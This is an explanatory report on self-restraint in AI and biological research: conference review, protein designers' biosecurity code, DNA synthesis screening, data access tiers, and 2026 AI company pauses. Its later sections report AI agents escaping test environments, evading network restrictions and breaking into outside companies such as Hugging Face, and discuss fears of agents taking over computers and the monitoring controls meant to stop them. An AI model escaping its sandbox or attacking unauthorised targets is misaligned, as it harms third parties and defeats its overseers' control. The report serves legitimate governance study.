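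These procedures cover much more than dual-use research, including privacy, consent and unfair treatment of particular groups. They include no list of worrying experiments like the seven in the Fink report, so reviewers must recognise dangerous methods without that guidance. Reviewers are also short of time. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, puts submissions to the 2025 conference at more than 25,000.

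A greater obstacle is that many authors post their papers on arXiv, a public server, before a conference reviews them. Rejection then denies the author prestige but leaves the method public. ArXiv's moderators check whether a submission is suitable scholarly work, but they do not conduct a security review like the one the NSA offered cryptographers.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* reports that arXiv has publicised sanctions in response to large numbers of citations invented by AI tools. The problem is growing quickly in medicine, where an audit found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. A rule against invented citations is fairly easy to enforce because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, but nobody can check in the same way whether a method will later help a criminal.

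### Disclosure rates and researchers' attitudes

Academic publishers' rules on disclosing AI use show how authors respond when asked for information that may count against them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that disclosure remains between 1% and 2% in the fields where anyone has measured it. The figure comes from a 2025 publication by BaHammam, which the review cites for a rate of 1.5% among medical manuscripts, so it is evidence about medicine rather than about science in general or machine learning.

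It also does not mean that 98% of authors broke a rule, since some of them did not use AI. But other studies suggest that use is much more common than disclosure, and authors have a reason not to disclose. BaHammam also reports that readers rate manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale of perceived quality when they learn that AI helped to write them. Authors who disclose their use of AI therefore risk lower ratings, even though everyone benefits from knowing how researchers use it.

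A statement about possible misuse creates a similar conflict, because an author who describes a serious danger invites more scrutiny than one who is vague. The review suggests following the example of clinical trial registration, in which researchers publish their plans before they begin. Many at first took the demand for registration as an accusation of dishonesty. Over about a decade, registration became a sign of good work, largely because leading journals required it. Conferences could try the same with misuse statements, but they would have to stop holding frank statements against a paper.

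Researchers appear to want more guidance than they have. In a survey of 6,215 researchers cited in the same review, 85% wanted regulatory guidance on using AI in research, and 58.7% wanted it from international institutions. The review also describes an April 2026 debate in which economists and innovation scholars voted on a motion that AI's benefits to science outweigh its risks and that existing self-regulation is sufficient. They supported it by ten votes to six before the debate and by nine to eight afterwards. Those who changed sides still accepted the benefits but no longer thought self-regulation was enough. The group was tiny, and both the survey and the debate concerned the use of AI as a research tool.

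The best-known evidence on researchers' attitudes to restricting AI research is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A majority thought that institutions in the field should review research for potential harms before publication. However, it is easier to support review in a questionnaire than to accept it when a reviewer wants to delay one's own paper. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the large commercial market for language models, so opinion may have shifted in either direction since.

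### Could NeurIPS build a scientific consensus?

In 2025, Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, proposed that the NeurIPS conference should, as well as reviewing papers, help AI scientists work out where they agree on questions that matter to governments. He argues that it has the standing to do this because it attracts researchers from across the field (more than 16,000 people attended in 2024) and policymakers respect it. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* already summarises the evidence, but Bommasani thinks its authors have too much work to build consensus as well.

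His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through discussion rather than voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and may record different interpretations. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

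Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials: a permanent working group, a special category for papers that seek consensus, and public debates with surveys. These could address which tests of a model's abilities are reliable enough for regulators to use, or when a model should come under stricter rules. A US executive order under President Biden set such a threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a useful measure of risk.

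He expects some researchers to object that NeurIPS is a scientific conference and should stay out of policy. He replies that it already publishes papers on policy, that its scope has always grown, and that peer review is itself a way for scientists to reach agreement. He would limit the work to questions that depend on scientific expertise and leave out, for example, whether governments should regulate AI at all.

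Bommasani argues that people with opposing views on AI can still agree on better measurements or on how to reduce an uncertainty. This is a response to the possible objection that the field is too divided. Some experts have predicted that AI will replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani adds that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first.

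Bommasani also acknowledges that critics of the IPCC say its search for agreement can make its reports play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He notes that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in how governments regulate it, but he thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems too optimistic. A conference can give a paper to a reviewer from another company, but a rule on computing thresholds could affect every large AI company at once.

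## What have the builders of biological AI models promised, and have they kept to it?

In March 2024 a group of protein designers published ten commitments about how they would conduct their research, a stronger pledge than the signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles had made. Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Designers use AI to invent new ones for vaccines, medicines and industrial enzymes, but some of their software could also help someone redesign a toxin or part of a virus.

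### From a summit in Seattle to a code

The code grew out of a meeting in Seattle on 25 October 2023, hosted by the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, whose director, David Baker, received a Nobel Prize in Chemistry the following year. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* describes a meeting of academics, companies, funders and government bodies, including the White House science office. Its main result was a plan to develop voluntary guidelines for researchers. Days later President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the White House promised strong new standards for screening synthetic DNA. So the designers wrote their code knowing that the government was already interested in their field.

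In January 2024, Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed in *Science* that every synthetic gene sequence be recorded in repositories that investigators would search only in an emergency, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024). The code that followed does not require such records.

Protein designers unveiled *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (2024) on 8 March at a conference in Boston. It had more than 90 signatures, Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported that day. A week later it had 154, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), a message to a network of laboratories that share protein-modelling software.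 According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, over 170 research team leaders signed in 2024. By 24 April 2025 the list had 186 names, only 32 more than it had a week after the launch.

The list includes Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who helped build the genome model Evo 2, and researchers at Microsoft, Merck and several start-ups. They signed as individuals. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, a signature does not imply an institution's endorsement, so a chief scientist's signature does not commit the company. Nobody from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program had transformed the field, was among the early signers. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the company followed Google's AI principles and had consulted widely before releasing AlphaFold. Two DeepMind researchers were on the list a year later.

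Unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, the protein designers did not pause any research. They wrote that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design "far outweigh the potential for harm" and that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an excuse to limit open science. They said developers should share their systems openly by default and restrict access only to those with "meaningful and unresolved risks".

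### The ten commitments

| | What signatories promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To do research that benefits society, and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Very little, since researchers judge for themselves what is likely |
| 2 | To support the response to outbreaks and other emergencies | Whether they took part, after the event |
| 3 | To buy DNA only from suppliers that demonstrably screen orders to the industry standard | Purchase records |
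| 4 | To support better methods of screening | Joint projects and publications |
| 5 | To evaluate their own software continuously, and to find and reduce all meaningful risks | Whether they published an evaluation, but not how hard they looked |
| 6 | To support better ways of evaluating such software | Joint projects and publications |
| 7 | To review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Whether the meetings took place |
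| 8 | To report concerning research practices | Almost nothing, because nobody can count the reports that people fail to make |
| 9 | To communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Papers and software releases |
| 10 | To revise the commitments when necessary and share them with newcomers | Published revisions |

The third commitment is the easiest to verify, because it depends only on whether a laboratory bought its DNA from a supplier that screens. Outsiders can't normally see a laboratory's invoices, but a funder or a journal could ask for them. The code suggests that journals might require screened DNA as a condition of publication.

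The fifth commitment matters more for the models themselves and is much harder to enforce. It applies to "meaningful" risks, but the code doesn't define "meaningful", so a developer who looks briefly and finds no such risks has arguably complied. The eighth commitment addresses the kind of silence that scientists kept in San Francisco in 1977 and before He Jiankui's announcement in 2018, but each signatory has to work out which authority is the appropriate one to tell.

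The code provides no monitoring or penalties, no body to receive complaints or audit signatories, and no procedure for removing someone who breaks a promise. Signatories are to carry out the commitments in ways "appropriate for them". The only sanction is disapproval from colleagues who learn of a breach.

*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, an AI newsletter article, described the commitments as having many general principles but relatively few concrete actions, and suggested they might forestall onerous regulation. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article, called them a crucial but insufficient first step. This was not a hostile judgement, since two of the article's authors had signed the commitments as supporters, a separate category for people who do not design proteins.

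### The workshop of January 2025

The designers continued to meet, discussing biosecurity at a conference in Washington State in August 2024 and in Copenhagen that November, and surveyed their colleagues. The results went into a public comment, summarised by Rosetta Commons (2025), to the US government's AI Safety Institute. Contributors to the comment complained that nobody had good evidence of how dangerous purely computational research was. They wanted the government to prioritise checks on DNA manufacture, and warned that even non-binding guidance can have far-reaching effects on research.

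Placing the checks at the manufacturing stage is convenient for protein designers, because DNA suppliers then do most of the checking. It is also sensible, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people who can download a design tool.

Later in January, a public event and a one-day workshop brought designers together with policy specialists. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) names the backers, who included CEPI, a funder of vaccines against epidemic diseases, and the charity Sentinel Bio. Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, published the recommended actions in June. They fall into three areas:

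- making DNA screening able to cope with AI-designed sequences;
- assessing the risks and benefits of particular design capabilities;
- creating forums where scientists and policy specialists can keep talking to each other.

The first area has produced the most visible results, including a study in *Science* in October 2025 and a campaign for a law. In the second, the US National Academies published a 110-page report in 2025 on how AI tools might affect biological threats and defences. But the Department of Defense requested that study, and a former director of Baker's institute co-chaired it, so it is weak evidence that the code changed anything. The third area is harder for outsiders to judge, partly because the designers promised to hold their reviews in secure meetings.

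### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Researchers who want to test a designed protein usually order DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews close matches. They also check who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. The sequence alone is not enough to judge an order, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* outlines both the sequence and customer checks.

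The industry standard in the third commitment comes mainly from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, formed in 2009, whose members screen voluntarily. The screening software they and others use works well on familiar threats. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent developers of these tools a blinded set of sequences, every tool achieved more than 95% sensitivity and 97% accuracy, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. But this was a baseline test built from existing screening recommendations.

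The larger weakness is that many suppliers do not screen. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns for compulsory screening, counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. IFP argues that two decades of voluntary measures have not persuaded enough of them to screen. A supplier that screens pays for staff time and may lose impatient customers, while everyone shares the benefit. Checking a customer by hand costs about $14, though AI assistance cut this to $1.18 in one study that IFP cites. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a supplier can also easily decide that the risk is not its responsibility.

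IFP modelled how much protection different levels of screening would give. When few suppliers screen, adding a few more adds almost no protection. The benefit rises quickly once more than half do, and IFP's target is 80%. IFP thinks total coverage is unnecessary because someone planning an attack would not know which suppliers check orders and report suspicious ones. This result depends on assumptions about how attackers respond to uncertainty, which nobody can observe directly. The protein designers' code includes a suggestion to publish a list of suppliers that screen, which would help honest laboratories keep the third commitment. IFP opposes such a list because it would also remove attackers' uncertainty.

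Funders have given the third commitment some force. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that executive orders from both Biden and Donald Trump made federal research money conditional on using suppliers that screen. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* recounts that the US health department had already issued voluntary guidance in 2023, and that a federal framework followed in 2024. The funding condition can also affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American grants.

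### The screening gaps that Microsoft found

Baker was also involved in the best example of protein designers keeping one of their promises, though the work began before they made the promise. While preparing for the Seattle summit, he worked with Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft to test whether screening would recognise a harmful protein after AI software had redesigned it. Nearly all the redesigned sequences passed four DNA companies' checks, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead on the US National Security Council, came to the workshop and told the researchers that they probably didn't want to distribute their paper.

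Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues took two years to publish their finding that existing screening tools could not reliably detect DNA sequences for proteins redesigned with AI. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes their work during that time with people from DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. By the time *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reported the finding, the team had developed and deployed fixes that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work, though detection was still incomplete. The danger was also partly hypothetical, since Microsoft describes the redesigned proteins only as potentially keeping their function.

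The Microsoft researchers withheld the most sensitive data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, decides who may see them. In 2012, the influenza specialists had seen no workable way to restrict access to such details. The Microsoft group had an easier problem, because relatively few people need to know exactly how screening failed, whereas laboratories worldwide monitor bird flu.

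The group followed the computer-security practice that Shevlane and Dafoe doubted would suit much AI research. The practice worked here because the weakness was in software that a small number of firms could update. However, a fix has no effect at a supplier that does not screen.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers can also limit what a biological AI model can do by choosing its training data. The builders of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data of the version whose weights they published.

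Both exclusions had measurable effects. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how changes would affect viruses that infect humans. ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The loss affects vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers, since both would want the same predictions.

Tests by several groups have raised doubts about how durable such exclusions are once the weights are public, as has the user who put viral data back into Evo 2 within a month.

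### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

If users can put data back, it matters who can get the data. In February 2026 Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, took up the appeal for data controls that more than 100 researchers had endorsed after the anniversary summit at Asilomar. They proposed to sort information about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it:

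- **BDL-0** is everything not in the other levels, which means the vast majority of biological data. It would stay unrestricted.
- **BDL-1** would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- **BDL-2** concerns viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, and covers properties such as which species they infect and whether they can cross to humans.
- **BDL-3** covers how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, escape immunity and resist treatment.
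- **BDL-4** covers changes that would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form.

The BDL names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond, so data at BDL-3 need not come from a laboratory at biosafety level 3.

Controls would become stricter at each step. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss logs of who opened a file, physical security keys and limits on how much anyone can download. For the most sensitive data they favour trusted research environments, which medical researchers already use for patient records. A scientist sends a program to run on the computers that hold the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Under the proposal, nobody could take the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data out of the environment. Existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, so the proposal would require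 new and expensive facilities.

The scheme would apply to newly created data. Viral genomes already in public databases would stay there. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Leaving existing data public limits what the scheme could achieve, but also makes it less disruptive than it first sounds.

The proposal assumes that a model cannot easily infer what a virus does from its genetic sequence, so it places experimental measurements of what viruses do at higher levels than sequences. Its designers acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. Several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If larger models improve at this, the upper levels will protect less than intended, and the designers say they would have to revise the scheme. They call the levels hypotheses and want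 researchers to train models with and without particular kinds of data to find out which kinds matter.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, raises a practical objection based on how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of the outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and in January 2020 that took time. An automatic exemption for any newly identified human disease would be safer, though it would release some data that later proved sensitive.

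Other specialists want to control access to the models instead. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, in January 2026, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed that developers set access to each biological tool according to its risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two ideas as complementary, but neither has yet become a rule.

### How many models have safeguards?

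The broadest evidence on what developers do comes from *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose language models. Sentinel Bio commissioned the count.

| Practice described by the developers | Share of all 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Any safeguard against misuse | 3.2% |
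| A risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| A test for dangerous capabilities before release | 2.3% |

Including the leading language models, 95% of which have safeguards, raises these figures considerably. Of the other, specialised models, 1.4% (around 17) have a documented safeguard, and about a dozen came with a risk assessment.

An earlier count, by Villalobos and Atanasov in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), had similarly found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguard. The two samples are too different to show a trend, since the earlier one favoured recent frontier models and the later one tried to include obscure ones.

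These numbers may overstate how far protein designers have fallen short of their code. Epoch AI used language models to read the papers, then checked by hand every safeguard the language models reported. This should have removed false reports, but the language models may have missed some safeguards, and developers may have taken precautions they did not describe. Many of the biological models also do nothing dangerous. A developer whose tool predicts whether a drug will dissolve breaks no promise by leaving out a filter for viruses, because the tool doesn't need one.

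The shortage of risk assessments is harder to excuse. Signatories promised to evaluate their software continuously, and a developer can't know that a tool is harmless without considering the question. A short paragraph explaining why a model poses no meaningful risk would have satisfied the ninth commitment and taken little effort. But neither count separates signatories from other developers. Someone could calculate a proper adherence figure by comparing the 186 names with those of the models' developers. Epoch AI removed the safeguard details from its public database to avoid helping people who might misuse them, but it gives them to researchers with a legitimate interest.

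In a narrower study, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological tools for their potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a follow-up project, reports that 13 received the worst rating, "Red". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives a figure of 61.5% fully open-source, which would be eight of the 13 if it describes the same tools. Open tools may still have safeguards, as the published version of ESM3 does, but the figure shows that concern about misuse had not led most of these developers to restrict access.

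Safeguards may be useful even if only some models have them. Epoch AI found that developers had adapted 253 of the models from existing ones, 58 of them from a single family, ESM-2. The decisions of a few teams therefore affect many later models, and those teams are easier to identify and persuade than a thousand university laboratories.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

The researchers who used Evo 2 to design bacteriophages set several limits for themselves. They chose viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people, and grew them in harmless laboratory strains. The underlying model had not been trained on viruses that infect humans or other animals. Their work, which *Science* published in 2026, produced complete viral genomes that functioned in the laboratory. According to IFP, some were so unlike any known virus that they would qualify as new species.

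No AI-specific rule required these choices, and US policy now leaves purely computational design largely unregulated. The researchers restricted both what the model learned and what they would build, so a failure of one restriction would not necessarily have caused harm. The second restriction resembles the use of weakened bacteria, which Paul Berg and his colleagues recommended in 1975.

But the limits hardly hindered their work, because they wanted bacteriophages and did not need a human virus to get them. Researchers who design vaccines or carriers for gene therapy often have to work with viruses that enter human cells, and the same limits would rule out that work. The limits also apply only to the people who adopted them. Another group could use similar methods for a different purpose, and the published paper shows that the approach can work.

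### The letter to Congress in 2026

On 3 June 2026, scientists, technology executives and former security officials published an open letter asking US legislators to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) names the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) as the main organisers. The text and signatures are in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

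The signatories want suppliers of synthetic DNA, and manufacturers of the machines that make it, to check sequences and customers. They also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order that passes the first check. Baker and Church proposed something similar in 2024. The signatories write that Congress should act in its current session and that states should consider their own requirements based on existing guidelines.

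Baker and Horvitz signed both this letter and the protein designers' code. The letter's other signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI; Martin Hellman, who had defied the National Security Agency over his cryptography papers in 1977; and John Glass, one of the biologists who stopped working on mirror cells. Leaders of DNA companies signed too, including those of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which both already belong to the industry's screening consortium (Quartz, 2026).

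Companies rarely ask for regulation of their own product, but these have a commercial reason to do so. They pay for checks that some of their competitors skip, and a law would make those competitors pay too. It might also favour large firms over small ones that find customer checks expensive. Neither motive makes the request wrong. IFP cites British research suggesting that compulsory screening in the United Kingdom would prevent £3.50 in pandemic damage for every £1 spent, although such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a pandemic from synthetic DNA.

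The letter's signatories call the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed" and say that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of the technology. That probably helps explain how people who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy could all sign it.

By June 2026, members of both parties in Congress had introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The European Union had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, Britain had made compulsory screening a priority, and New Zealand had introduced legislation. If the American bill passes, the third commitment of the 2024 code will largely become law, but the legal duty will fall on the companies that sell DNA, not on the scientists who promised to buy it carefully. The promise to evaluate AI models before release would remain voluntary.

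## Can researchers restrain work done inside competing AI companies?

Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer could give up their own experiments in 1974, but an AI researcher at a large company rarely controls the work. Training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, and managers decide what runs on them.

The company also decides what outsiders learn. Cryptographers depended on Anthropic to tell them that unreleased versions of its language model, Claude, had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 November 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, the attack requires impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

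Delay is also more expensive. A biologist who waited in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery, while a company that waits can lose customers and the money it needs for computing. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

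Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees can argue with their managers, resign or appeal to the public.

### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

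No leading laboratory paused in response to the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its schedule and made no commitment to the signatories. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. That same month Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI.

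Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to learn how to control later models, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei has an interest in this account, since his company kept training models. The 2023 letter calling for a pause also proposed using the six months to write shared safety rules. But his objection is reasonable. Paul Berg's group had asked for a pause on particular experiments, with a committee to study their hazards, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted to stop a whole class of models whose dangers were still mostly in the future.

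*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to make the request more specific by tying a pause to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. It is easy to agree with this when nobody has defined "sufficiently dangerous" or said whose test would decide.

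### What laboratory staff asked for in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped their closed environment during one of its cybersecurity tests and broken into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

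It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August Willison was quoting a total of 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Amodei and several of his co-founders; Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Musk's company was conspicuously missing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of publication:

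| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable headcount and include people who do no research. The high share at Anthropic is also weak evidence of willingness to defy an employer, since employees who signed there were agreeing with their chief executive. The anonymous signatures suggest that some people did think signing was risky.

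The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They wanted the option to gain time, but said every company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. So they asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to control the pace of development.

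None of the signatories promised to stop any work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a request for tools to use if a slowdown becomes necessary.

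Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz thought Soares was too harsh because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures, which is probably true. But the mild wording also makes the signatures weaker evidence of what the signatories would accept, since someone who supports creating a way to restrain AI work may still object to using it.

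OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to slow AI development "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research on self-improving AI pointed to the same need. The endorsements meant that staff and employers agreed on the statement, whereas Berg's letter had never needed employers' agreement. They also meant that the employees had put no pressure on their companies to act before the government did.

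### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably that summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a large group of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet. He did not want training to stop. He proposed three steps:

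1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of continuing access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
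3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, but the other two depend on rivals and governments. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains how the second might work. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain rate, the company would have to pass specified safety tests before developing it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use in training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

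Altman agreed the same day. The Indian news agency ANI reported that he had pledged to match the commitment on evaluators and that Musk had posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. On 15 September, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that companies could be careful on their own without the whole industry slowing down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's chief scientist, however, had signed a statement about the pressure on companies not to be careful.

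Karpf accepts that competition is driving companies towards recklessness but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. A leader loses less under rules that everyone must follow than by holding back alone, though this doesn't show that Amodei was insincere.

### What the companies did

Seven months before his essay, Anthropic had weakened its own promise to pause. Its earlier safety policy committed the company to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Whether Anthropic pauses now depends on how close its rivals are as well as on how dangerous its own models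 are, so two evenly matched companies that both followed the new policy would both continue development.

The halts of that summer were responses to earlier incidents. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI described the pause more narrowly on 18 August, as a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Anthropic announced its own halts on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

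| Halt | Who decided, and on what condition | What came before it | Who could check | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for release | OpenAI alone | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI; outside groups investigated the breach | After two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI alone | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | 28 August |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Anthropic alone | Breaches during its own tests | Anthropic | After several weeks, for the training |
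| OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools | OpenAI alone, until it trusts new safeguards | An agent evading network restrictions on 20 September | OpenAI | No date announced in September |

News agencies differ on the cause of the last halt. The Press Trust of India, summarising OpenAI's report, attributed it to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier episodes in which agents had probed US government websites.

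The companies made these halts independently and did not make them conditional on rivals halting too. This is some evidence that one company can stop despite competition. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable products while its competitors continued. But the halts were short or limited to certain activities, and a company that cannot control its own agents has selfish reasons to stop using them. The halts show that a company will pause to repair a visible failure, which is easier than pausing because of a danger that nobody has yet seen.

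As far as is publicly known, outsiders had to rely on the companies' own accounts of the scope of each halt. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but investigators cannot tell from an attack's logs whether the company's other computers are idle. Embedded evaluators could help, and Anthropic's had begun work by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

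### The White House accord

On 29 September leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and adopt four layers of control:

- controls during training and use that track whether models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
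- internal teams that check these controls and fix problems;
- outside auditors who assess whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and makes sure managers act on them.

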